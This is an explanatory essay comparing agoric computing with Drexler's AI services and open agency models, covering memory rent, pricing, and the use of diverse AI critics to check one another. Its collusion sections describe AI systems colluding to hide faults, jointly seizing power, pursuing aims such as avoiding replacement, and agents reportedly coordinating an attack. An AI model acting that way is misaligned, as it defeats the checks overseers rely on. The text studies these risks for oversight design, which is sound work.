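Objects often hold memory for a long time, so they rent it. They all pay the same rent, set at the highest bid that failed to get space. Each object sets a maximum rent above which it will give up its space, so a newcomer willing to pay more can replace it. Fast memory costs more than disk space, so an object that moves to disk pays less rent but serves its clients more slowly.

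Most objects can pay rent from what they earn, but some are valuable even though nobody has ever used them. *Incentive Engineering* gives the example of a plan for dealing with an asteroid impact. Such an object charges its clients a retainer fee, a regular payment for staying available, and the clients can pass the cost on to their own clients. An object that nobody refers to has no one to charge, so it runs out of money and the landlord evicts it.

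Eviction replaces garbage collection, in which a system looks for data that no program can reach and frees the memory. It also handles a case that is difficult for ordinary garbage collectors, in which useless objects refer to one another in a loop and each is on a different company's machine. The companies could discover that the whole loop is useless by moving the objects onto one machine, but they may not trust one another enough to do so. If the objects have to pay rent, nobody needs to find the loop, because it has no outside income and its objects are evicted when they run out of money.

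If ten clients all want the asteroid plan to stay available, each would prefer the others to pay the retainer fees. Miller and Drexler propose adding a surcharge to every later use of the plan and dividing it among the clients that paid retainers, in proportion to what they paid. A client that relied on the others then has to pay when it uses the plan.

They acknowledged weaknesses in this scheme. It depends on estimates of how often clients will use an object, and they had no settled way to make the first estimates. A landlord might evict a useful object because its emergency requests for money took too long to reach a client who could pay. The scheme also uses much more computing than ordinary garbage collection. They recommended it only for large, long-lived objects, which could manage their own small pieces of data in the usual way.

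Once memory and processor time both have prices, an object can work out when to trade one for the other. *Markets and Computation* gives a rule for caching, which means storing a result to avoid computing it again. Leaving aside the cost of making the decision, an object should store a result when:

storage cost per second < requests per second × cost of recomputing

If a result is requested 0.5 times a second and each recomputation costs 5 units, recomputing costs 2.5 units a second. The object should store the result while storage costs less than that. If new programs arrive and push the storage rent up to 3 units a second, the object should discard the result. If processor time then doubles in price, recomputing costs 5 units a second and the result is worth storing again. Each object applies the rule to its own results, so nobody has to compare all the results in the system.

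Prices can also lead objects to make one another's work cheaper. If a lookup table has users on many machines and some of these users can change it, Miller and Drexler would keep it on one machine, which makes reading it slow and expensive. If nobody could change it, every machine could have a copy. The table can therefore charge a high retainer for the right to make changes, so that users who don't need the right give it up.

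### What the services model offers for each job

The nearest thing to a reported cost in Drexler's model is the penalty for computation that developers include in training. In its simplest form, a system's score might be:

score = quality − *w* × computation

Suppose one version of a translator has a quality of 90 and uses 100 units of computation, while another has a quality of 84 and uses 40. If *w* is 0.05, the first version scores 85 and the second 82. If *w* is 0.2, they score 70 and 76, so training favours the one that uses less computation.

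The weight *w* acts as a price in this formula, but developers choose it and it stays fixed after training. An agoric translator with both versions could use the better one at night and the cheaper one on a busy morning. Because developers set *w* to shape the system, a weight high enough to keep out unwanted skills may be a poor guide to what the same computing is worth to someone else.

Drexler says less about allocation. Caps limit the resources each service uses, and some person or system supplies them, but he gives no rule for dividing them among services.

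Drexler does cite an alternative to rules like the agoric one for caching. In 2017, Carbune and colleagues proposed using machine learning for small decisions inside ordinary programs, such as which items to drop from a cache. A learned rule might well predict future requests better than an agoric object could, since Miller and Drexler's formula uses the object's estimate without specifying how to make it. But the learned rule needs a measure of success. For one owner's cache, this could be how much recomputing the cache avoids. If two firms' caches compete for the same memory, the measure also has to include how much each firm's recomputing matters, which firms in an agoric system would show by what they paid.

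Centralised learning affects the third job, paying authors. Drexler notes that if N copies of a system are in use, each has to cover only 1/N of the training cost. Training that costs $1 million comes to $10 per car if 100,000 cars use the result. This makes development affordable, but someone still has to pay for it. Drexler observes that companies already promote "AI as a service" to other companies, so presumably he expected developers to earn money in the ordinary way.

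Miller and Drexler wanted people who write small components to be paid too, but anyone who can copy a program can avoid paying to use it. They considered selling "opaque boxes", sealed computers that would run encrypted programs and erase the key if anyone tried to break in. They also considered keeping programs on a few secure machines and selling access over a network. AI companies now commonly sell access to their leading language models this way, at a price per token. Payment by use has therefore become normal in the market for AI services, although it is not part of Drexler's model.

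In Drexler's account, developers judge training algorithms by their novelty and promise as well as their current performance, so a good idea can survive before it has customers. In an agoric system, an investor could save such a program by paying its rent in return for a share of later earnings. The author of an unpopular program would then need to convince only one investor, rather than whoever controls a laboratory's machines.

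### Whether Drexler rejects prices

Drexler objects to some things that could come with prices, particularly highly capable agents that maximise money. But a service can use prices without seeking revenue. It could receive a fixed budget, choose the cheapest adequate supplier, return what it didn't spend, and then stop. His argument for bounded tasks is therefore not a reason to exclude prices.

Drexler's discussion of centralisation doesn't exclude prices either. He thinks AI research could remain spread across many groups or become concentrated in one that has much better tools. He treats the centralisation of organisations, the integration of their tools and the division of tasks as only loosely connected. The services model allows for groups buying services from one another if research stays spread out. It also allows for a single dominant laboratory that assigns its machines by instruction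 or runs a market among its own teams.

Drexler seems to have left the question open, perhaps because it made little difference to his dispute about whether advanced AI has to be a single agent. But his own proposals raise it. He wants several systems to suggest answers to difficult questions and others to criticise them, so somebody has to decide how many critics to assign to each question. A price would show what another critic costs, but it wouldn't show the full benefit if the critic also protects outsiders who pay nothing.

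### Knowledge that nobody can collect

Leaving allocation open is risky if Hayek was right that no planner can collect the knowledge that prices let people use. Much of this knowledge concerns particular times and places. In his best-known example, tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users economise. They don't need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

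Centralised learning answers part of this argument. A developer with records from a fleet of cars can know more about driving on wet roads than any single driver. Cars can automatically send the kind of detailed knowledge that Hayek doubted people could pass to a central planner. Drexler adds that a fleet makes human advice practical, because when one car meets a new situation, an adviser can deal with it and every car can then use the answer.

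But what the fleet learns about wet roads will still be true tomorrow, whereas the value of a processor to a particular client may change within minutes. Suppose three teams want the same machine at two o'clock:

- The first team has a demonstration at three and can't do it without the machine.
- The second team could wait until the evening and lose nothing.
- The third team could use a smaller model and get slightly worse results.

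If a scheduler relies on each team to rate its urgency from 1 to 10, the second team might as well say 10, because a high rating takes nothing from its budget. If using the machine costs a team 50 units of its budget, the second team will probably wait and the third will probably use the smaller model. Neither has to explain its plans to the scheduler.

A scheduler might learn from experience that the second team can usually wait. Such learning makes central planning more practical than it was when Hayek wrote, especially if the same situations recur. It works less well in new situations, and a team that discovers how the scheduler allocates time may change its behaviour to get more.

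Prices have a weakness here too, because what a team will pay depends on its budget as well as its need. If the first team has only 40 units left and the second has 1,000, the second may get the machine even though it could have waited. Within a company, managers can give larger budgets to more important teams, but then the market depends on a central decision about what is important.

Hayek's argument is therefore most serious for a services economy with many owners, where nobody has the authority to set the budgets or collect all the records. A company that runs its own services could more easily do without internal prices. It might waste some computing, but it can see most of what its services do and can order its teams to share.

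### Why agoric computing did not spread

In 1988, Miller and Drexler gave three reasons why nobody had yet built agoric systems. Better programming tools had let one person, or a small team whose members trusted one another, manage increasingly large programs, so the need wasn't urgent. Small systems didn't justify the overhead of accounts and negotiations. And large computer networks mostly served universities and governments, where the reward for writing useful software was reputation. Miller and Drexler expected markets to become more attractive as systems grew. Systems have since grown enormously, but their parts still rarely buy memory from one another, so size alone was not enough to bring about such markets.

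The admirer of agoric computing who responded to Hanson's post had a different explanation, that prices often give programs the wrong incentives. Suppose a lookup service holds some data. Keeping only one copy is efficient, but it makes the service a monopolist. Five programs value a lookup at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a lookup costs nothing to provide and that the service must charge everyone the same price.

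| Price | Programs that buy | Income of the service | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 12 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The service earns the most by charging 6. That price excludes two programs it could have served at no cost, and excluding them loses 6 of the possible 30 units of value.

High prices also distort the choices of programs that can still afford the service. In the caching example, recomputing a result cost 5 units and a program needed it every two seconds. If a monopolist charges 8 units instead, requesting the result costs the program 4 units a second. If storage costs 3 units a second, the program will store the result, although recomputing it would cost the system only 2.5.

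A programmer who noticed this could merge the service with the programs that call it, which would end the charges between them. But the combined program might be a monopolist towards its own clients, and programmers would then have the same reason to merge it with them. If programmers kept doing this, they would eventually have no market left.

Prices are used both to show costs and to pay authors, and in this example the two uses conflict. A price of zero would match the cost of a lookup but pay the author nothing, while a price of 6 pays the author but overstates the cost. The starting rules in *Incentive Engineering* avoid this conflict because objects following them charge only what they spend, but Miller and Drexler also wanted authors to earn royalties.

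They did expect competition to bring prices down eventually, and they thought charging for copies would exclude even more occasional users than charging per use. *Markets and Computation* gives the example of Xerox, which had trouble selling early photocopiers outright but could charge for their use. These are good answers for software that companies sell to one another, where buyers already put up with monopoly prices. They are weaker inside a single company, whose programmers can normally use one another's code for free.

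Several people replied with other explanations. One was that markets are most useful among people with different goals, and most programmers work alongside others who share theirs. The first companies to adopt agoric computing might gain little until many others had adopted it too. Another was that software handling money needs much better security than most existing programs have. Miller had spent years trying to replace insecure languages and operating systems, with limited success. A third was that computing had become cheap while programmers remained expensive, so a company would lose money if it paid someone for several days to save a few dollars' worth of processor time.

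Internal charges can also go wrong when a market doesn't set them. One reply described a university that charged its departments rent for rooms, which left some rooms empty. Someone else pointed out that an auction would have lowered the rent until a department wanted the room.

Perhaps the best reply was that agoric computing did spread, in a coarser form. Cloud companies rent out computing much as Miller and Drexler's landlords would. At the time of the discussion, Amazon charged $0.00001667 per second for each gigabyte of memory a program used, or about 6 cents an hour. Customers can write programs that adjust their own memory and processor use to save money.

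Cloud prices do most of what agoric prices were meant to do, but for companies and whole applications rather than small objects. Few programs check prices while they run. Some large companies let their teams bid for machines, but they don't usually work out the cost of each request. Caching makes this difficult because the first request for a result may be expensive and the next one almost free.

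### Markets for AI agents

AI agents built on language models remove some of these obstacles. They often work for different owners, they can compare offers written in ordinary language, and they don't need a programmer to write a negotiating strategy for every purchase.

In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Peyman Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents could greatly reduce the cost of using markets by searching, negotiating and making contracts on people's behalf. This might make very small payments practical, because an agent could make thousands of decisions that people find tiresome, such as whether a web page is worth a cent. Shahidi and colleagues also expect new problems. Agents may send far too many enquiries and job applications if sending them takes almost no effort, and sellers may find ways to make their prices harder to compare.

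In their 2025 paper *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, who later described the patchwork AGI, ask what kind of agent market people should want. They classify these markets by whether people design them or they emerge on their own, and by how easily money and other effects pass between them and the human economy. They think the current path leads to markets that nobody has designed and that are closely connected to the human economy. A crash among agents could then harm people. Miller and Drexler meant the agoric market to join the human economy.

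One of their proposals, based on the work of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, addresses unequal budgets through auctions in which each person's agent starts with the same amount of virtual money. In the earlier example, the team with the demonstration could then outbid the team that could wait. Equal budgets don't make the agents equally skilled, though, so a person with a better agent may still get better deals.

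Researchers have begun to test how well language models trade. In *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, another 2025 paper, Anand Shah and colleagues ran more than 1,000 auctions with language models as bidders. The models behaved much like cautious human bidders. They strayed further from the best strategy when they had to submit a single sealed bid than when the price rose step by step and they only had to decide whether to stay in.

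The processor auction uses sealed bids because a sleeping process can't follow a rising price. In a sealed second-price auction, the best strategy is to bid what the slice of processor time is worth. Once someone has worked out that value, a short conventional program can do the bidding perfectly, so there is little reason to use a language model for it.

Agents need more judgement to trade in open markets. In 2025, Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace, in which some agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result when a perfect search tool found the right businesses for them, but did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer. If buyers choose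 this way, sellers have little reason to lower prices or improve products.

Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs tried a market with real money in 2025 by letting a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, the model said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them, and the shop lost money. In a second trial, with newer models and better tools, Anthropic made the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and the shop mostly stopped losing money.

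## Competition and the problem of collusion

Agoric systems rely on competition between sellers to reward better software. Drexler's services model also uses competition, but mainly to catch mistakes, with some AI systems proposing answers and others trying to find flaws in them. Both arrangements fail if the supposed rivals work together against the people who rely on them.

### Competing for customers

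In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler ask what kinds of behaviour would spread in a computational market. They begin with two tournaments in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod had programs play the prisoner's dilemma. In each move, two programs choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing each other's choice. Each scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores nothing.

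In a single move, a program always scores more by defecting. But Axelrod's games averaged 200 moves, and a simple program called TIT FOR TAT won both tournaments. It cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move. Over 200 moves, two copies of it score 600 points each. A program that always defects scores only 204 against TIT FOR TAT, and 200 against a copy of itself.

Selling software is a similar game. A seller that takes money for a worthless program is defecting, and a buyer that notices can go elsewhere and warn others. Miller and Drexler expected dishonest sellers to do well at first, while many buyers were careless, and then to do worse as careful buyers prospered. Sellers would still take customers from one another, but because encapsulation makes theft impossible, they could do so only by offering something customers preferred. Each would compete to do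 "a better job of cooperating with the rest of the world."

Payment then determines which software spreads. In human markets, this happens indirectly. A clever way of organising a factory may make its owner rich, but the method owns nothing, and other firms often copy it badly. In what Miller and Drexler call a direct market, a successful program could spend its earnings on more processor time and make slightly different copies of itself. Programs that had helped create it would receive a share of its income, so inventing better software would also be profitable.

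### Competing to find mistakes

Drexler's Future of Humanity Institute report describes a different use of competition. Engineers developing a complex system commonly compare several proposals, ask for independent reviews, and have a "red team" attack a design that a "blue team" defends. Drexler expects AI services to do the same work, even with superhuman ability.

Suppose three services each design a bridge, and three others act as critics, looking for loads or weather that would make the designs fail. A critic succeeds if it finds a fatal weakness, whether or not the bridge would have sold well. In a market, that weakness would reduce the design's sales only if buyers learned of it.

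Drexler also replaces market selection with deliberate development. Developers decide what a service is for, then build, test and release it, collect feedback, and upgrade it. AI systems can do more and more of this work, but the steps stay the same, and a new version has to pass its tests before anyone relies on it.

Miller and Drexler argue that markets combine design with evolution, since people design products and investors can support a promising one through early failures. Biological evolution can't do this, because an organism that gets worse usually dies out before it can get better. The two models differ mainly in who selects the software and when. In the agoric model, customers select it after release by paying for it, while in the AI services model, developers select it before release by testing it.

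Whether customers or testers are better at catching a fault depends on the fault. Customers soon notice that a translator is slow, but they may never notice that it leaks their documents, which a tester could check. But testers find only what they think to look for, and thousands of customers will use a program in ways that no tester imagined. Drexler allows for this by including assessment after release. For very capable systems, he seems right to put testing first, because customers in a market learn about faults from failures, and some failures would be too harmful to risk.

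### Rewards that go round in circles

Components may come to be rated highly without being useful, whoever selects them. Miller and Drexler's example is EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's self-revising program, in which some rules rated how interesting other rules were, and highly rated rules received more processor time. One rule got the highest possible rating by listing itself as a creator of whatever rules the program judged interesting.

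Lenat dealt with such parasites partly by moving certain judging rules to a protected level, where the rest of the program couldn't change them. Miller and Drexler objected that the protected rules could then no longer improve. Stopping rules from rewarding themselves wouldn't be enough either, since they could still reward one another. If a judge consistently rates a rule highly, the rule gains by passing some of its resources back to the judge, which gives a friendly judge more influence.

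Their solution was a conserved currency, which objects can pass on but not create. A rule can give out high ratings freely, but it can't pay money it doesn't have. Suppose two useless objects hold 40 units between them, pay each other 10 units every round, and together owe 2 units of rent a round. Their payments to each other cancel out, so they have 38 units after the first round and run out after 20. A larger ring would run out in the same way, as do loops of useless objects that can't pay rent on their memory.

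A conserved currency stops a group of objects from profiting just by paying each other, but when money comes in from outside, they can still collude against the client who supplies it. Suppose a client pays a reviewer 5 units to check a program that costs 50, and the program's seller secretly pays the reviewer 10 to approve it. The reviewer and the seller both profit at the client's expense, even though nobody has created any currency.

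Miller and Drexler acknowledge that fraud and monopoly would remain problems in a computational market. To eliminate fraud, an official would have to understand every promise that objects made to one another, in every format they used. Miller and Drexler prefer to rely on wary buyers and reputation services, and to let objects register trademarks that no other object could forge.

The services model has no internal currency, so a critic that approves every design won't go broke, and it will keep running until somebody notices. Developers could check it by planting known faults in some designs and counting how many it finds. This is something like Lenat's protected level, because the systems being judged don't control the tests. But the developers can revise the tests, so protecting them is less of a handicap than it was in EURISKO.

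### Why Drexler thinks collusion is avoidable

Planted faults reveal a critic that is lazy or incompetent. They are less useful against a critic that is capable of finding faults and chooses when to report them. Some people therefore dismiss the idea of using superhuman AI systems to check one another, because they expect the systems to collude. Drexler's reply assumes that developers can build systems that answer questions with superhuman skill and can control what information each one receives. It doesn't assume that any of them is honest. The argument runs roughly as follows:

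1. People ask several systems to propose answers, and several others to criticise the proposals.
2. One critic can expose a deceptive answer, so the deception works only if every critic keeps quiet.
3. Keeping every critic quiet gets harder as the critics become more numerous and more varied, and as they know less about one another.
4. Developers can choose how many systems to use, how they differ and what each one knows.
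5. The choices that hinder collusion are also good engineering, so developers have other reasons to make them.
6. People can therefore get trustworthy answers from a group of systems, even if they can't trust any member of the group.

The 2019 report gives five conditions that affect collusion. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) restates the argument and adds a sixth condition, limits on communication.

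| Condition | Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Ordinary reason for the harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Few systems | Many systems | More proposals give better answers |
| Defectors | A plot that can succeed without everyone | A plot that fails if anyone defects | Any critic may catch a bad answer |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Proposers and critics have different jobs |
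| Communication | Free exchange between any two systems | A few limited channels | Fewer unwanted dependencies |
| Repetition | Repeated moves that everyone can see | Single moves, mostly hidden | Fixed versions give stable results |
| Knowledge | Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge | Each system gets only what its task requires |

The condition on repetition reverses the lesson of Axelrod's tournaments. In the agoric market, sellers stay honest because they expect to meet the same buyers again. Drexler's proposers and critics might learn to protect each other for the same reason, so he prefers versions that remember nothing between jobs. Clients can still record how well each critic performs, which gives them some of the benefits of reputation without requiring the critics to remember earlier jobs.

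However, a system that remembers nothing from one job to the next may still have learned habits in training. If developers trained a proposer and a critic together over millions of rounds, and the scoring happened to favour leniency, both could already be inclined to cooperate when deployed. The single-move condition therefore has to cover how developers train the systems as well as how they use them.

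The step about defectors also depends on people recognising a true warning. If a critic says a program will crash on a certain input, anyone can run it to check. But if the critic says a rival's plan for national defence contains a subtle trap, the rival will deny it, and people may be unable to tell which system is lying. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest for claims that are hard to discover but easy to check.

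The argument is relevant to what Drexler borrowed from agoric design because of its timing. In a footnote to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he recalls that Marvin Minsky urged him around 1990 to publish the idea of checks and balances among diverse, untrustworthy AI systems. This was only about two years after the agoric papers, which also proposed ways to get good results from components that nobody had to trust. He doesn't mention those papers in the footnote, though, and checks and balances are a much older idea in politics.

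### Whether very capable systems would cooperate anyway

Many people are unconvinced that collusion can be prevented. If twenty systems are all much smarter than the people in charge, and all would gain by cooperating, it seems rash to assume that people can stop them. The systems may find a method that no designer considered. They may not even need to exchange messages, because each could predict how the others will reason and cooperate with those it expects to cooperate in return.

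Giving the systems different goals doesn't remove the incentive to collude. Suppose two systems want incompatible futures. Each values its own future at 1 and gets 0 if the other wins or if people stay in control. If they seize power together and then toss a coin for it, each can expect 0.5. They would have nothing to gain from cooperating only if their goals were exactly opposed, so that whatever one gained the other lost.

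Developers can easily give systems opposed scores, for example by rewarding a critic for each fault it finds and deducting the same amount from the proposer. But a system may not end up pursuing the score it was trained on. The proposer and critic could both pick up some other aim, such as avoiding replacement, and cooperate on that.

Drexler answers that his critics, who say collusion is inevitable, must show that it would occur in every possible arrangement of AI systems, whereas he needs only one arrangement in which it wouldn't. Describing a different arrangement in which systems would collude doesn't refute his argument. He agrees with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2015 that the case for robust collusion rests on many unstated assumptions.

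This is a good reply to anyone who rules out the whole approach, but it is less helpful to a developer who has to decide whether a particular set of systems is safe. A safe arrangement may exist without anyone knowing how to recognise it, and the developer then needs an estimate of how likely collusion is.

Drexler also denies that a highly capable system must have goals that would make collusion worthwhile. A critic that only maps designs to lists of faults has no use for a share of the future. This point probably matters more than anything in the table, but it depends on his claim that bounded tasks produce bounded aims. If that claim is wrong for some systems, the conditions in the table have to prevent collusion by themselves. Drexler thinks they still could, because systems able to infer a great deal from little information would also infer that collusion was risky, since some of the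 other systems were unlike them and had the job of exposing them.

Copies of one model are a harder case, and companies often use copies in several roles. If a model would deceive people as a proposer, a copy acting as its critic may reason the same way and keep quiet. Drexler accepts that people sometimes have to treat several copies as a single source of information, and he would use different systems for proposing and criticising. Where developers use copies, he suggests denying them a shared clock so they can't coordinate the timing of their actions. Developers could also restart a copy many times from the same saved state and see whether it behaves differently when its circumstances change.

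Adding more systems can also make collusion easier. Authoritarian rulers often keep their inner circles small because a large circle gives plotters more possible allies. Suppose any three systems could carry out a harmful plan together. Five systems contain 10 possible groups of three, and twenty contain 1,140. Larger numbers help only when a plot needs everyone's cooperation. Hiding a fault requires every critic to stay quiet, but breaking into a computer doesn't require every system to take part.

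Another objection is that critics have to think about deception to detect it, so a single system that knows only about materials science, for example, might be safer than a group trained to watch one another for lies. This seems right for some tasks, but many critics don't need to think about minds. A service that looks for weak joints in a bridge has to understand steel, and it does the same work whether the designer was dishonest or careless.

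### Evidence from prices and from an incident

Pricing experiments show that programs can cooperate without exchanging messages. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated competing sellers that set prices by Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. The sellers could see one another's past prices but had no other contact. They learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the others responded with a price war and then gradually returned to high prices. Adding sellers weakened the effect but did not eliminate it.

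In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer told language models to seek long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, but the models still settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the instructions' wording affected how high the prices went.

These markets had few sellers, repeated moves and visible prices, all of which are on Drexler's list of conditions that make collusion easier. The results support his list, but they also show that blocking messages is not enough to prevent collusion when systems can watch each other's actions.

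Collusion is more troubling for agoric systems, where objects trade repeatedly and buyers need to compare prices. A conserved currency doesn't protect against it, because the colluding sellers' extra money comes from customers. Miller and Drexler thought theory might not settle how serious monopolies would be in a computational market, and suggested building markets without special safeguards and observing the results. The pricing experiments are a small version of this test, and their results so far are a reason to want safeguards.

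In August 2026, METR reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated and cooperated in an attack on another company's systems. Several of Drexler's conditions were absent: the agents found a way to communicate, they could see some of what the others were doing, and the attack didn't need all of them to take part. The incident therefore doesn't refute his argument, but it shows that developers can't assume they have met a condition just because they designed for it.

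### Errors that coincide

Checkers can also fail together without colluding. Suppose three checkers each miss a certain kind of flaw 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% of the time. If they all miss the same flaws, the figure is 10%, and the second and third checkers add nothing.

Different language models' errors are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong answers per question, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

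Models shared more errors if they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture or were similar in size. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Buying from both companies would therefore have given a client almost no diversity.

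More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after controlling for company, architecture and size. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using a different measure. Some of the trend may be an artefact, because good models appear to fail together when the answer key is wrong. Even so, the trend is bad for a plan that relies on very capable systems to check one another.

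Shared errors matter even more when one model judges another. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it checks will mark the mistake as correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges also underrated more accurate models, since a judge that gets a question wrong can't give credit for the right answer.

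Adding more judges doesn't help much. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small language models as judges, gives a formula for the variance of a panel's error:

variance = ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

Here *K* is the number of judges, *ε* is how often each one errs, and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. With nine independent judges that each err 10% of the time, the variance is 0.010. With a correlation of 0.42, the variance is about 0.044, almost as high as the 0.045 for two independent judges.

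A correlation of 0.42 is realistic, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports this average for leading models from different companies that judged the same pairs of answers. The figure within Google's Gemini family was 0.40, so choosing judges from different companies made no real difference. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. Going beyond five judges brought almost no benefit, and no way of weighting the votes could make up for the judges' shared errors.

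Voting can even give worse answers than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models answered legal questions. The majority's answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Drexler's scheme doesn't have to rely on majorities, however, because a single critic can expose an error. For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the fifteen models gave the right answer, but it is hard to know which model to believe. A critic that could cite the relevant article of the legal code would let a person check the answer, whereas a vote only shows how many models agree.

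Having models argue doesn't reliably solve this either. In *SLMJury*, no debate between judges was more accurate than its strongest member working alone, and the best panel of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. The judges were small models that only had to say whether an answer was correct, so critics that look for specific faults and give evidence might do better.

The same problem can affect competition between firms. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same kind of job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview at all. If the employers had chosen at random and independently, only about 0.3% would have been left out. Some of those excluded were presumably unsuitable, so the gap isn't all due to error. But an applicant whom the models rank too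 low can't count on another employer to correct the mistake.

Drexler treats diversity as natural in a services model, because services do different jobs and learn from different data. Now that general models do many of those jobs, developers have to create diversity on purpose, and choosing the best model from each of several companies is a poor way to do it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that leading models share fewer errors with weaker, openly available models than with one another, so adding weaker judges brings in more independent evidence. Adding them doesn't always make the majority more accurate, since weaker judges also make more mistakes.

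A developer who wants independent critics may therefore do better to use different methods than to add more models. A program that simulates loads on a bridge also makes mistakes, but it is unlikely to make the same ones as a language model. The developer can also plant faults to see which critics catch what the others miss. A mediocre critic that catches the faults others miss is more useful than another excellent one that doesn't.

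## Open agency: separate systems propose, evaluate and carry out plans

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler describes an open agency as a group of AI systems and people in which some systems propose plans, others assess them, people choose one, and further systems carry it out. He recommends this arrangement for large undertakings, such as building a factory or developing a drug, instead of a single agent that plans and acts by itself.

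### From a goal to finished work

The model starts from the way people already use generative models, which are systems that produce text, images or designs in response to a prompt. One prompt can yield many different outputs, and people discard most of them. Drexler proposes treating plans in the same way. The work then goes roughly like this:

1. People state a goal in a prompt, which can also contain a budget, a rough sketch or earlier plans to follow.
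2. Several different generative models each write several plans.
3. Different critics compare the plans and look for faults.
4. People choose a plan with the critics' help.
5. Task-oriented agents carry out the plan in small steps, each with a schedule, a budget and a way to hold the agent to account.
6. Separate systems monitor the results, and people revise the plan as the results arrive.

These steps describe roles, and one very capable model could fill all of them under different prompts. Drexler writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence." A sceptic had argued that splitting AI into services either loses what makes it intelligent or leaves a complete AGI, with all its dangers, inside one of the services. Drexler answered that he had never assumed any limit on AI systems' intelligence when he argued for having them check one another. On this view, a very capable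 system may fill one of the roles, so safety has to come from what each role allows a system to see and do, and from the conditions that make collusion difficult.

### Agents and agencies compared

Drexler compares the two designs on eight points.

| | Unitary agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Inside the agent, by default including a desire for power | In the prompts that people give to planning models |
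| Plans | Inside the agent, and possibly secret | On the table for people and critics to compare |
| Actions | The agent acts, perhaps against opposition | Many task-oriented agents take small steps |
| Control | People face a powerful system that may deceive them | Independent monitors help people revise the plan |
| Changing the goal | The agent may resist | People write a new prompt |
| Understanding the plan | People may be unable to read it | Other systems have to read it in order to act on it |
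| Seeking power | An open-ended goal may give a reason for it | Each task has limits on time and money |
| Getting the goals right | People may have only one chance | People keep developing and directing the systems |

Drexler doesn't want an open agency for every task. Driving a car or playing a board game takes fast decisions by one person, and a unitary agent may do such jobs efficiently and without causing problems. Building a factory takes many skills over several years. Drexler thinks that merging its planning, management, construction and auditing into one opaque process would be expensive and would only seem simpler.

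Drexler also thinks dangerous agents may appear no matter what other people build. The remaining systems would then have to make the worst goals impossible to achieve, which he concedes may take a degree of human cooperation that is hard to get.

### Language models in separate roles

*Role Architectures*, which Drexler published in March 2023, explains how language models could do these jobs even if they sometimes misbehave. A public chatbot has to handle anything users type, and the Bing chatbot and ChatGPT had both misbehaved when many people probed them. A model in a fixed role receives only certain inputs and can take only certain actions, so it has to behave well in far fewer situations. Drexler also wants each proposal, assessment and action to matter little by itself. An agency could then use models that usually do roughly what people want but occasionally make serious mistakes.

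The tasks are episodic, so the model keeps nothing from one to the next. A model can write a thirty-year plan in a few minutes and then stop, so a long plan doesn't need a long-lived planner. Some jobs do need lasting memory. For example, a design system might add to a library of engineering designs over many projects. Drexler would like people to be able to read such a library and audit where its contents came from, but he admits this might make the systems less capable. He also describes companies carelessly letting models read web pages where people have posted the models' earlier outputs, which would give those models an unplanned memory.

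Drexler expected readers to ask why anyone would bother with roles if one model could do everything. He replied that the same model could help design and fill the roles, so people might as well have the transparency and safety that roles provide. He thinks machine learning's "bitter lesson", that simple methods tend to beat complicated ones, applies to building models but not to using them.

Drexler says that adding roles takes few resources, because two similar roles may need only different prompts, and cross-checking uses processor time instead of salaries. Experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Yang and Shi suggest that this is too optimistic for some work, since coordinated teams often did worse than single agents on the same budget. But those teams mostly divided up the work of carrying out a task. Asking for several plans and criticising them before work starts may add less overhead,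 because the planners don't have to keep one another informed.

Since 2024, Drexler has developed the model further in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*. His essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* calls it the "AI Agency Architecture" and adds competition at three stages. Planning models compete to write the best proposals and critiques, advisers compete to identify problems, and the agents that do the work "compete to provide reliable results on budget and within schedule." Drexler adds that a sensible plan always includes arrangements for changing it, so he doesn't regard correction as a separate problem.

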